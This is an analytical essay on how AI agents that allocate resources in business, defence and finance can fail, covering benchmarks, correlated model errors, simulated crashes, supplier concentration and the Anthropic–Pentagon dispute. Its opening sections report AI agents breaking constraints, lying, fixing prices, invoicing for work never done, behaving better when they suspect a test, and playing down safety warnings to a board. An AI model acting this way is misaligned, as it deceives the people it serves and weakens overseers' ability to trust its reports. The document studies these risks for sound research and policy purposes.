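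*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety limits. In one version of each scenario, the instructions told the agent to achieve the result, and in the other they only mentioned an ideal figure. When the researchers later asked models to assess their own breaches, the models often judged them unethical.

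### From simulated to real conduct

All of this misconduct took place in simulations, and some of the models identified them as such. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better.

Or it might treat them worse, because a model that expects testers to be watching has a reason to behave well in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into shortcuts, and it took one in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings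 very tentative.

In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because nobody can correct the test results for this effect without such an estimate.

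A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort its score as well as its behaviour. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, kept its orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came 12th.

Real deployments are few and small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven physical vending machines under the control of agents. Unlike the agents that formed cartels, the agent in Project Vend gave discounts to anyone who asked. But the agent that invoiced strangers for work it had never done was running a real business. Simulations are good evidence that a model can lie or fix prices under particular instructions, but poor evidence of how often it would do so in a real company.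 Nobody yet has enough real cases to estimate that.

### How well the remedies work

The obvious way to fix an incomplete objective is to add what is missing. This worked well in the health programme because hospitals already had records of illness. Conduct is harder to add because misconduct can go undetected. A company could fine its vending agent $20 for each justified $2 refund it refuses, but if auditors catch only one refusal in 20, the fine averages $1 per refusal and the agent still gains an average of $1 by refusing. Each item in the objective also needs a weight, and these weights are estimates that can be as wrong as the clerk's 2.6.

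Constraints don't require a weight. A rule that the factory must build at least 20 trucks would have changed the mistaken plan to 20 trucks and 60 batches, raising its true worth from 200 to 220. If 2.6 had been correct, the rule would have lowered the plan's worth by only 4. However, someone has to think of the rule in advance.

A constraint must also apply to the right quantity. In *EAIR* (2026), several customer service agents could each approve up to $20 in compensation, and the company-wide cap was $40 a quarter. The agents broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those every payment was within an agent's own limit. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, average total payments rose from $63 to $72, while the share of customers served to the required standard stayed at 7.3%. Software that kept a running total could have blocked the extra payments, but no program that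 simple can block a false claim about a rival's prices.

Estimates of uncertainty help with the second kind of fault, the wrong number. If the planners had known only that a batch was worth either 2 or 2.6, they could have compared the two possible mistakes. Making only shells loses 30 if the true value is 2, while keeping the original plan loses 6 if it is 2.6. So switching to shells makes sense only if 2.6 is more than five times as likely as 2. But uncertainty estimates would not have helped the health programme, which would have sent the nurses to the wrong patients even if its cost forecasts had been perfect.

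People must then catch what the other remedies miss, and they depend on what is reported to them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave eight models ambiguous safety warnings in 3,600 trials. When told to maximise profit, the models rated the same warnings as less severe, and the share of cases they passed to the board fell by 13.9 percentage points. The instructions never told them to ignore safety, and warned against both hiding material risks and raising needless alarms. A board that relies on such a model for its warnings will overrule the model less often than it should.

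Even people with better information may correct too few of a system's errors. Doctors could use their own judgment to enrol patients whom the health software had not selected automatically, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this undid only a small part of the bias. The researchers found the bias by comparing the software's scores with diagnoses and test results. A manager who sees only an agent's summary and its bank balance can't make a similar comparison, so the company would need to keep the agent's emails, orders and refund requests where the agent can't edit them, and pay someone to read a sample.

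## Why automated allocators can fail at the same time

If a hundred factories take a price from the same forecasting model, an error in that price spoils a hundred plans in the same week, whereas a price mistyped at one factory spoils only that factory's plan. Backup systems and competitors normally limit the harm from any one failure, but they can't if they fail at the same time.

### Common-cause failure

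Suppose a factory runs three planning systems, and each gives a badly wrong answer 1% of the time. The factory is in trouble only when all three are wrong together. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as a corrupted stock file that they all read, the chance rises to about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher.

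Engineers call this common-cause failure, and more backups do little to prevent it. Adding a fourth system that reads the same file leaves the risk at about one in a thousand. Better software doesn't reduce the risk either, unless it can detect a bad file.

How often all three systems fail together depends almost entirely on the share of failures with a common cause. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, they fail together about once in 10,000 trials, and if it is 50%, about once in 200. Joint failures are rare, so a company can run its systems for years without learning which of these figures is closest to the truth.

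### The variance floor

Shared errors also matter when no system fails outright. A tyre manufacturer cares about the total number of tyres ordered. If one garage chain orders 20 too many, it makes little difference to the manufacturer, because another chain will probably order 20 too few.

Suppose N allocators each make an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

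Var(sum) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term shrinks as the number of allocators, N, grows, but the second stays at ρσ². If 100 garage chains each place an order whose error has a standard deviation of 20 tyres, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 200 tyres when the errors are independent and nearly 1,700 when their correlation is 0.7.

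The same formula shows how many independent systems a group is worth. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of independent systems:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten systems with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent systems. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a million such systems would be equivalent to only 1.43 independent ones.

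A single independent forecaster is therefore valuable. Adding one that is as accurate as each of the ten systems but has unrelated errors, and weighting it properly, raises the group from the equivalent of 1.4 independent systems to 2.4. Even a forecaster with twice the error variance adds the equivalent of half a system. This is a good reason to keep an experienced buyer or an old ordering rule after installing a more accurate system.

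### How similar language models' errors are

In an experiment by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Wang and Saxena (2026) mention this finding in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, but it is narrow. The forecasters were all copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they answered questions from a test about popular misconceptions and bet on their answers in a simulated market. The 1.4 figure is calculated from the correlation between their errors, which was 0.70. The market got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and going from 5 copies to 40 did not help.

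Copies of one program ought to make similar mistakes, so comparing different models is more informative. Across models of about the same size from four families, the correlation between errors was 0.40. At that correlation, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The test may exaggerate the similarity, because all the models were trained on text containing the same myths.

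Part of the similarity comes from preference training, which steers a model towards the answers that people like best. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Telling the copies to play different parts, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, is an easy but weak remedy. It lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

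Larger models from rival companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors. Earlier research usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

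Some of that 0.77 is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if their methods have nothing in common. But all three models also overestimated how often the events would happen, which is a shared fault. The models are now well out of date.

Spiro also looked for signs that people were absorbing the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts did not move towards the models' forecasts more than the facts explained. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters and scored far better than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

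### Capable models and shared information

Correlated errors are especially dangerous in a market because everyone's orders move the same price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in three steps.

The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap. This response is useful because it pushes the price towards the true value. They then compared the parts of the models' orders that the gap didn't explain, such as a tendency to follow trends.

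The models' leftovers were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A single model's leftover had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. By the formula above, that is about the same reduction as averaging two independent models.

The link with capability is less certain than the 21 pairs might make it seem, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The most capable model listed, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also some way behind the best models of December 2026.

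These results are consistent with the finding that mixing model families helps, because Begin and colleagues compared different models with copies of a single one, while Ross and colleagues compared only different models. A company gains something by not running everything on one model, but adding a second supplier probably won't make its systems independent of each other.

The next step was a simulated market for one asset, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later dropped to $90. Each simulation used one language model, whose agents traded alongside random traders. As the agents' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they agreed on roughly the right value. The average pricing error was $1.33 with a small Gemini model, the most aggressive trader, and $2.10 with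 Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious.

In the last step, every agent read the same false commentary, which put the asset's value 25% to 30% below what the agents' own data showed. Pricing errors now rose with the models' share of the market. When models did all the trading, the errors were five to seven times those in a market of only random traders. With harmless commentary, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is worse than chance.

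Comparing the models with random traders is somewhat unfair, because random traders don't read the news and so can't be misled by it. The experiment also included no human traders, who might have believed eight unanimous comments too. The experiment is better evidence about shared information than about shared models. A fund that buys a second model but gives it the same news feed still has the larger problem of shared information.

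### Why firms choose the same system anyway

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a more accurate algorithm can make a group worse off once everyone adopts it. In their model, two employers hire from the same applicants. A shared algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either employer's staff, yet the average quality of the people hired can fall when both employers use it. The employer who chooses second must take the runner-up on the shared list, whereas with a separate ranking it would assess everyone still available independently. This can happen without a breakdown or outside shock, and each employer may still prefer the algorithm whatever the other does.

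The same conflict appears when firms choose suppliers. Suppose two factories make the same vital part, and each depends on one supplier. Human buyers pick a sound supplier 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A shared AI system picks a sound supplier 95% of the time, but each of its mistakes affects both factories.

| | Human buyers | Shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given factory stops | 10% | 5% |
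| Chance that exactly one factory stops | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both factories stop | 1% | 5% |

Each factory halves its own risk by switching to the AI, but the country becomes five times as likely to lose both. The shared system is still better if losing both factories does less than 4.5 times as much harm as losing one. That is probably the case for office chairs, but for insulin or artillery shells it could well be better to keep the human buyers. The factories have little reason to make this calculation, because much of the harm falls on customers when both stop.

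### The Flash Crash of 2010

Markets had a severe simultaneous failure long before language models could trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. As prices fell, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading, as designed, and buyers became scarce. American shares fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared for a few minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

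In the Flash Crash, most of the programs worked as designed, and they weren't copies of one another. They reacted in similar ways to the same falling prices, and each reaction made the others more likely to sell or stop trading. A regulator who had inspected any one of them would probably have found nothing alarming. Knight Capital's failure two years later, by contrast, came from one firm's faulty software.

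The futures market stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers had time to see that the price was too low, and they returned.

### Simulated crashes and halts

Wang and Saxena tested whether AI agents would deepen a crash of similar size. They recorded how three language models traded in a range of market conditions, then filled a simulated market with agents that followed those recorded decisions. Each agent managed 300 shares and decided once every four minutes. A large seller outside the group then started a crash.

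| Agents in the market | Protection | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.2% |
| 400 based on GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 9.2% |
| 400 based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 10.8% |
| 400 based on a mixture of the three models | None | 12.8% |
| 400 based on DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 17.3% |
| 400 based on DeepSeek V4 Flash | Exchange's trading pause | 12.9% |
| 400 based on DeepSeek V4 Flash | Automatic halt or hard limits | 9.2% |

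The DeepSeek agents made the crash much worse because they tended to sell after a large fall when they were already losing money. GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so its agents had no effect. The mixed group did about as much damage as the average of the three separate groups (12.4%), which suggests that mixing helped simply by diluting the worst model's effect. The danger came from many agents sharing a bad selling habit, since 400 agents that shared a harmless habit did not worsen the crash.

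More frequent decisions made the crash worse. The fall reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes. The fall was 13.3% when each agent kept its own schedule, which spread out their orders.

Two protections outside the model each removed the agents' effect completely. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a model to respond. The other put a hard cap on each agent's position and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The freeze sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily. With 400 agents, this happened 0.6 times per calm hour for DeepSeek and 2.4 times for Gemini.

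The effect of a limit depends critically on what happens when an agent reaches it. A traditional stop-loss order sells a position when the loss gets too large. With stop-losses at 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price falling by more than half, because each wave of selling pushed other agents past their own limits. A rule that protects one fund can be disastrous when every fund uses it. The budget caps that worked in the beer game didn't have this side effect because they only prevented purchases.

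These results come from a simple market with one asset, a fixed true value and traders who always bought when the price was too low. Real buyers may run out of money or be too afraid to buy. The exact percentages therefore mean little for real markets, but the mechanism is believable because it resembles the 2010 flash crash.

### Market-wide halts

Exchanges can also halt all trading at once. The United States had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it required a fall of 10%, so the Flash Crash never triggered it. The rule now stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps each share within a price band and pauses trading in that share if its price stays at the edge of the band.

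The second rule, the exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's table, removed only about half of the extra fall. Its price band follows the average price of the last five minutes, so in a steady decline the band moves down with the price. The protections inside the agents' own trading systems reacted sooner.

Trading halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. This happened on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the breaker, partly because investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. An AI agent that knows the threshold could do the same much faster. The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and regulators did not suspend it, so whether a halt backfires depends heavily on the thresholds and the length of the pause.

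The Bank of England is studying whether AI requires new safeguards, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞 on a June speech by the bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden. The bank is considering circuit breakers or emergency stop switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a crash.

### Experiments in which models herd less than people

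The best counterevidence comes from economists at the US Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, which means ignoring your own information to follow the crowd. The original players were 32 finance professionals. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each player could see what earlier players had done and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time.

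Four language models played two versions of the game in the professionals' place. The models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When the models ignored a hint, they traded against the crowd. Markets might have fewer bubbles if investors took advice from such models.

However, the models were partly making a mistake. In one round of the second version, earlier purchases had raised the price to 62. A player who took those purchases into account would have valued the asset at about 83, even with a bad hint, so every player should have bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only the hint, valued the asset at 30 and was ready to sell.

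In slides from June 2026 with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) report what happened when they told the models how to make the most profitable choice. These are the results for the second version of the game:

| | Professionals | Models | Models told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd regardless of the hint | 6% | 0% | 47% |

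The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Any firm that trades with AI will want that improvement, so the models' reluctance to herd could disappear where it would do the most good. This kind of herding helps prices reflect scattered information sooner, but it can also make them overshoot.

The models also shared an odd weakness. They did well when green meant good news and red meant bad, but when the colours were swapped, they traded directly against their hints in 25% of decisions. They had learned the usual meanings of green and red from people's writing, a common cause that no developer chose.

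Herding and monoculture are different problems, and Hansen and Lee say they did not test monoculture. Herding requires agents to see what others are doing, but two copies of a model can make the same mistake without any information about each other. In the experiment, each player had a separate hint. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same headline, and if each follows only its own information, they will all place the same order.

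*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also notes that no experiment has tested whether agents rely more on what others do when markets are under stress. Evidence from real markets is even scarcer. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research finding that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Investors consulting the same chatbot could explain this, but so could other changes in the market at the time.

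### Bank runs and regulators' tests

Simultaneous action can cause harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a million savers tell their AI agents to keep their money in the safest account with the best interest rate. If a rumour spreads about one bank, each agent is right to move its owner's money, because moving early costs little compared with what the owner could lose by moving late. The bank can't sell its loans within the hour to repay all these savers, so it fails even if the rumour was false.

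Bank customers can rush to withdraw their money at the same time without AI. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. AI agents could make runs faster by removing the time people need to hear the news and decide. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave this warning in November and also raised the problem of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (Bank of England, 2026) records a suggestion by one member of an industry group convened by the Bank that agents may actively drive customers' behaviour, which would call for stronger controls such as stop switches.

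Regulators have started to run tests of their own. In April Breeden told British lawmakers that the Bank's simulations would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). Its main experiment is *Project Logos*, a collaboration with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The project will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market, compare them with simple rule-based traders and look for what makes them act alike. BIS (2026) listed it as ongoing in June. By October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the whole financial sector (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

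The comparison with rule-based traders is the most valuable part of Project Logos because it addresses how much language models add to a risk that markets already have. The trading programs that failed together in 2010 did so without language models.

### One flaw across factories, armed forces and markets

Factories, armed forces and markets depend on some of the same things, so a single fault could reach all three. Several of these shared dependencies have already failed on a large scale, though none of the cases below began with an AI allocator.

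| Shared dependency | How one fault could spread | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | A new version makes the same mistake for every user | None on this scale |
| Operating systems and security software | A bad update stops computers everywhere | July 2024: a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals |
| Cloud data centres | Agents and their databases go offline | October 2025: a fault at Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted banks, shops and government websites |
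| Satellite timing | Wrong clocks upset trading records, power grids and communications | January 2016: a 13-microsecond error in GPS time set off alarms in telecoms equipment for hours |
| Electricity | Factories, data centres and exchanges lose power together | April 2025: a blackout covered most of Spain and Portugal |
| News and price data | Every agent acts on the same false figure or headline | April 2013: a false report from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account led automated traders to wipe $136 billion off share values in minutes, according to Wang and Saxena |

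Most of these cases were outages, which people notice at once. A factory can use last month's plan for a day or two, and a fund can stop trading, but a power grid can go only minutes without its allocator, and an army under attack may not have much longer. The harm from an outage therefore depends on whether staff can still do the work by an older method, a skill they lose if they never practise it.

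A wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one, but it is less likely to affect every user at once. A flaw that ruins a model's answer to a factory about steel may not affect its answers to a fund about shares or a supply officer about trucks. Armed forces also keep many systems on separate networks, which protects them from some public outages but not from a flaw inside a model they have copied onto those networks.

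The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release makes it more likely that supply officers, purchasing departments and Robinhood's customers will all be using the same new version during its first weeks. Staggering the updates would be a simple precaution. If the armed forces waited three months, millions of other users might find the worst faults first.

Automated allocators in production, the military and finance are most likely to fail at the same time if they rely on the same forecast. Suppose a widely used model greatly overestimates the chance that a major oil shipping route will close. Manufacturers stockpile plastics, funds buy oil and air forces buy fuel early. The price of oil rises, which seems to confirm the forecast, and the model's next estimate is even higher. Each buyer could defend its decision by pointing to the market price. There is no known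 case of this happening through AI, and it would happen only if many organisations acted on the forecast without much checking.

The research offers little help in judging the risk. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold outside finance. They apply the same reasoning to hospital billing, but without an experiment. Wang and Saxena extend their results to healthcare, law and other fields by comparing how agents work in each. Neither paper tests agents in a factory or an armed force, or across production, the military and finance together. The Bank of England found that agents still have a limited role in critical financial work, which suggests that a simultaneous failure of AI allocators is unlikely to be catastrophic today, at least in finance.

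Nobody has measured the share of failures with a common cause across these fields, but organisations could begin without waiting for a disaster. A bank, a parts factory and an air base could each switch off their main AI model for a day and record which decisions stopped, which ones staff could still make, and which other suppliers depended on the same model.

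## Who gains power when few firms supply the allocators

A company that supplies the same AI model to a hundred steel buyers can affect all of them even if nothing malfunctions. Suppose each buyer spends $10 million a year, and the supplier adjusts the model to send 2% of their orders to a mill it partly owns. This shifts $20 million in orders to the mill each year, but each buyer sees a change of only $200,000, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary change of plan.

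The supplier has gained power over steel budgets it doesn't own. Supply, ownership and control of the objective can each become concentrated while the other two stay spread out:

| What is concentrated | Example | What stays spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of models and computing | British financial firms rent most of their cloud computing from three companies | Thousands of firms hold the money and set their own objectives |
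| Ownership of the resources | The US defence department owns nearly all the country's heavy weapons | Several companies sell it AI, and many commanders set the aims of particular operations |
| Ability to set the objective | A regional grid operator decides what its dispatch software minimises | Many companies own the power stations, and several sell optimisers |

In the steel example, a dominant supplier used its position to secretly change the allocator's objective. Power can also shift the other way, when an owner buys up its suppliers. The danger is greatest when the same few people end up controlling production, military and financial allocation.

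### The AI supply chain

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a case study of concentrated AI supply in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The case study covers generative AI, which includes language models, and includes three questions to ask about any AI service that banks buy.

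A service is critical if losing it could seriously impair a bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. Concentration is reliance on one provider or a few, and substitutability is how easily a bank could switch to another. If a thousand banks used the same model to draft memos, an outage would delay that work by an afternoon, but it could stop a large part of the economy if the model also approved their payments and took six months to replace.

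The answers differ along the supply chain, which the board divides into five layers:

| Layer | Examples of suppliers | What makes them hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, TSMC | The most concentrated layer; new rivals take years to grow |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | Huge past investment, and high costs for customers who leave |
| Training data | Large platforms and data vendors | More users bring more data, which improves the service and attracts more users |
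| Pre-trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral | The cost of research, computing and data |
| Applications | Varies by task | Ties to software the customer already uses |

The figures come mainly from British surveys. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three most-named suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for models (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% for data. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网). These figures are based on mentions rather than spending, so they are only a rough guide to market share.

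UK financial firms are relying more on outside suppliers for AI, especially for the systems they rate most important. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems rated most important, the share rose from 35% to 53%, though only 7% of all systems had that rating in 2026. These figures imply that firms gave the rating to about 10% of bought-in systems, compared with 5% of those built in-house. In 2024 the two shares were almost equal, at roughly 16%.

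Customers also know little about the systems they buy. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank without that knowledge would struggle to notice a 2% tilt like the one in the steel example.

Buying from more suppliers helps less than it seems to, because the largest technology companies operate in several layers of the AI supply chain. A bank with models from two developers may run both in the same company's cloud. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, protect better against a supplier's demands. A bank that keeps its own copy can continue using it whatever the developer decides, although it still needs chips to run it.

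The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily customers could replace their AI suppliers. This is a serious gap, because a large market share gives a supplier little power if its customers can leave within a day. The board suggests collecting estimates of the cost and time of switching. A regulator could get more reliable figures by asking a few banks to switch suppliers as a drill.

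### Britain's critical third parties regime

Britain has begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then demand information from the company, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it.

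The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no companies for the first 18 months. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused", Bruce reports. The first designations took effect on 13 July and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

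On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. BlackRock has supplied investment technology to other institutions through its Aladdin platform for more than 20 years (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Of the services these nine firms provide, Aladdin is probably the closest to a shared allocator.

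The list contains no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Three of the cloud companies also sell models, but supervision covers only the services the financial system depends on. The Treasury can add as many suppliers as it likes, though it expects the number to stay small. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the costs of supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

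The European Union moved sooner and named more companies. It designated 19 in November 2025, and British and European regulators agreed in January to cooperate (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech*, 2026). Research from the European Central Bank has since strengthened the case for including AI developers. It found that a shared technology can expose firms to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

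Even if the list were complete, suppliers would keep most of their power. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that oversight covers only the resilience of the services. The rules are meant to keep a model running, so they do not stop its owner from doubling the price or forbidding a use.

### Palantir, Anduril and the Pentagon

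The newer defence suppliers look small by revenue. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, analysed procurement records for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that favours stricter oversight of military AI. In the 2025 fiscal year, Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, earned $912 million. Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, earned $76 billion, more than 40 times their combined total.

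Palantir and Anduril are growing very fast. Palantir's defence revenue was $15 million in 2011, and Anduril's was $27 million in 2019. Over the past decade, Anduril had the highest typical growth among the 100 largest defence contractors, and Palantir had the fifth highest.

The Pentagon has grown more dependent on a few firms in ways that their revenue doesn't show. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one that includes licences for the Maven Smart System and is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Other companies' products also rely on Palantir. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI use it for key components, and Anthropic supplied its model to the armed forces through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. A contract won by a start-up may therefore do little to reduce the Pentagon's reliance on Palantir.

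Procurement law used to give the government some protection when it had only one possible supplier. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, contractors had to certify their costs so that officials could judge whether a price was fair. Congress has raised the contract value that triggers this requirement from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, about a ninefold increase after inflation. It has also exempted companies that don't usually sell to the armed forces.

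Defenders of these changes say the paperwork discourages new companies, which would make concentration worse. They have a point about small start-ups. But the Pentagon now wants to rely on market competition to keep prices down, and competition can't do that once 100,000 people use one company's software and no rival product could replace it quickly.

The industry also has people inside the government. A former senior director at Anduril became under secretary of the Army in 2025. Palantir's chief technology officer and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. The under secretary promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril, and the Army says the reservists will have no role in its contracts. Toh and Ayoub worry that the reservists' advice could still increase demand for their companies' products. This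 is a reasonable concern, but Toh and Ayoub give no example of it happening.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, a contract dispute tested how much leverage a model supplier and a government have over each other. The Pentagon had hired Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025 to develop military uses of their models, and it later approved Anthropic's Claude for classified systems. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Toh and Ayoub, the standoff followed reports that American forces had used Claude in the January attack on Venezuela.

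On 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused to give way. His statement said that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also said the department had threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to drop its limits using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the department would be treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

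The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, with limits it described as similar to Anthropic's. American strikes on Iran began on 28 February, and the armed forces used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

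Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the two designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company illegally for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

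Each side had a serious argument. The department argued that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and commanders have good reason to fear a supplier that could object in the middle of a war. Anthropic argued that it could choose what to sell, and that the law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

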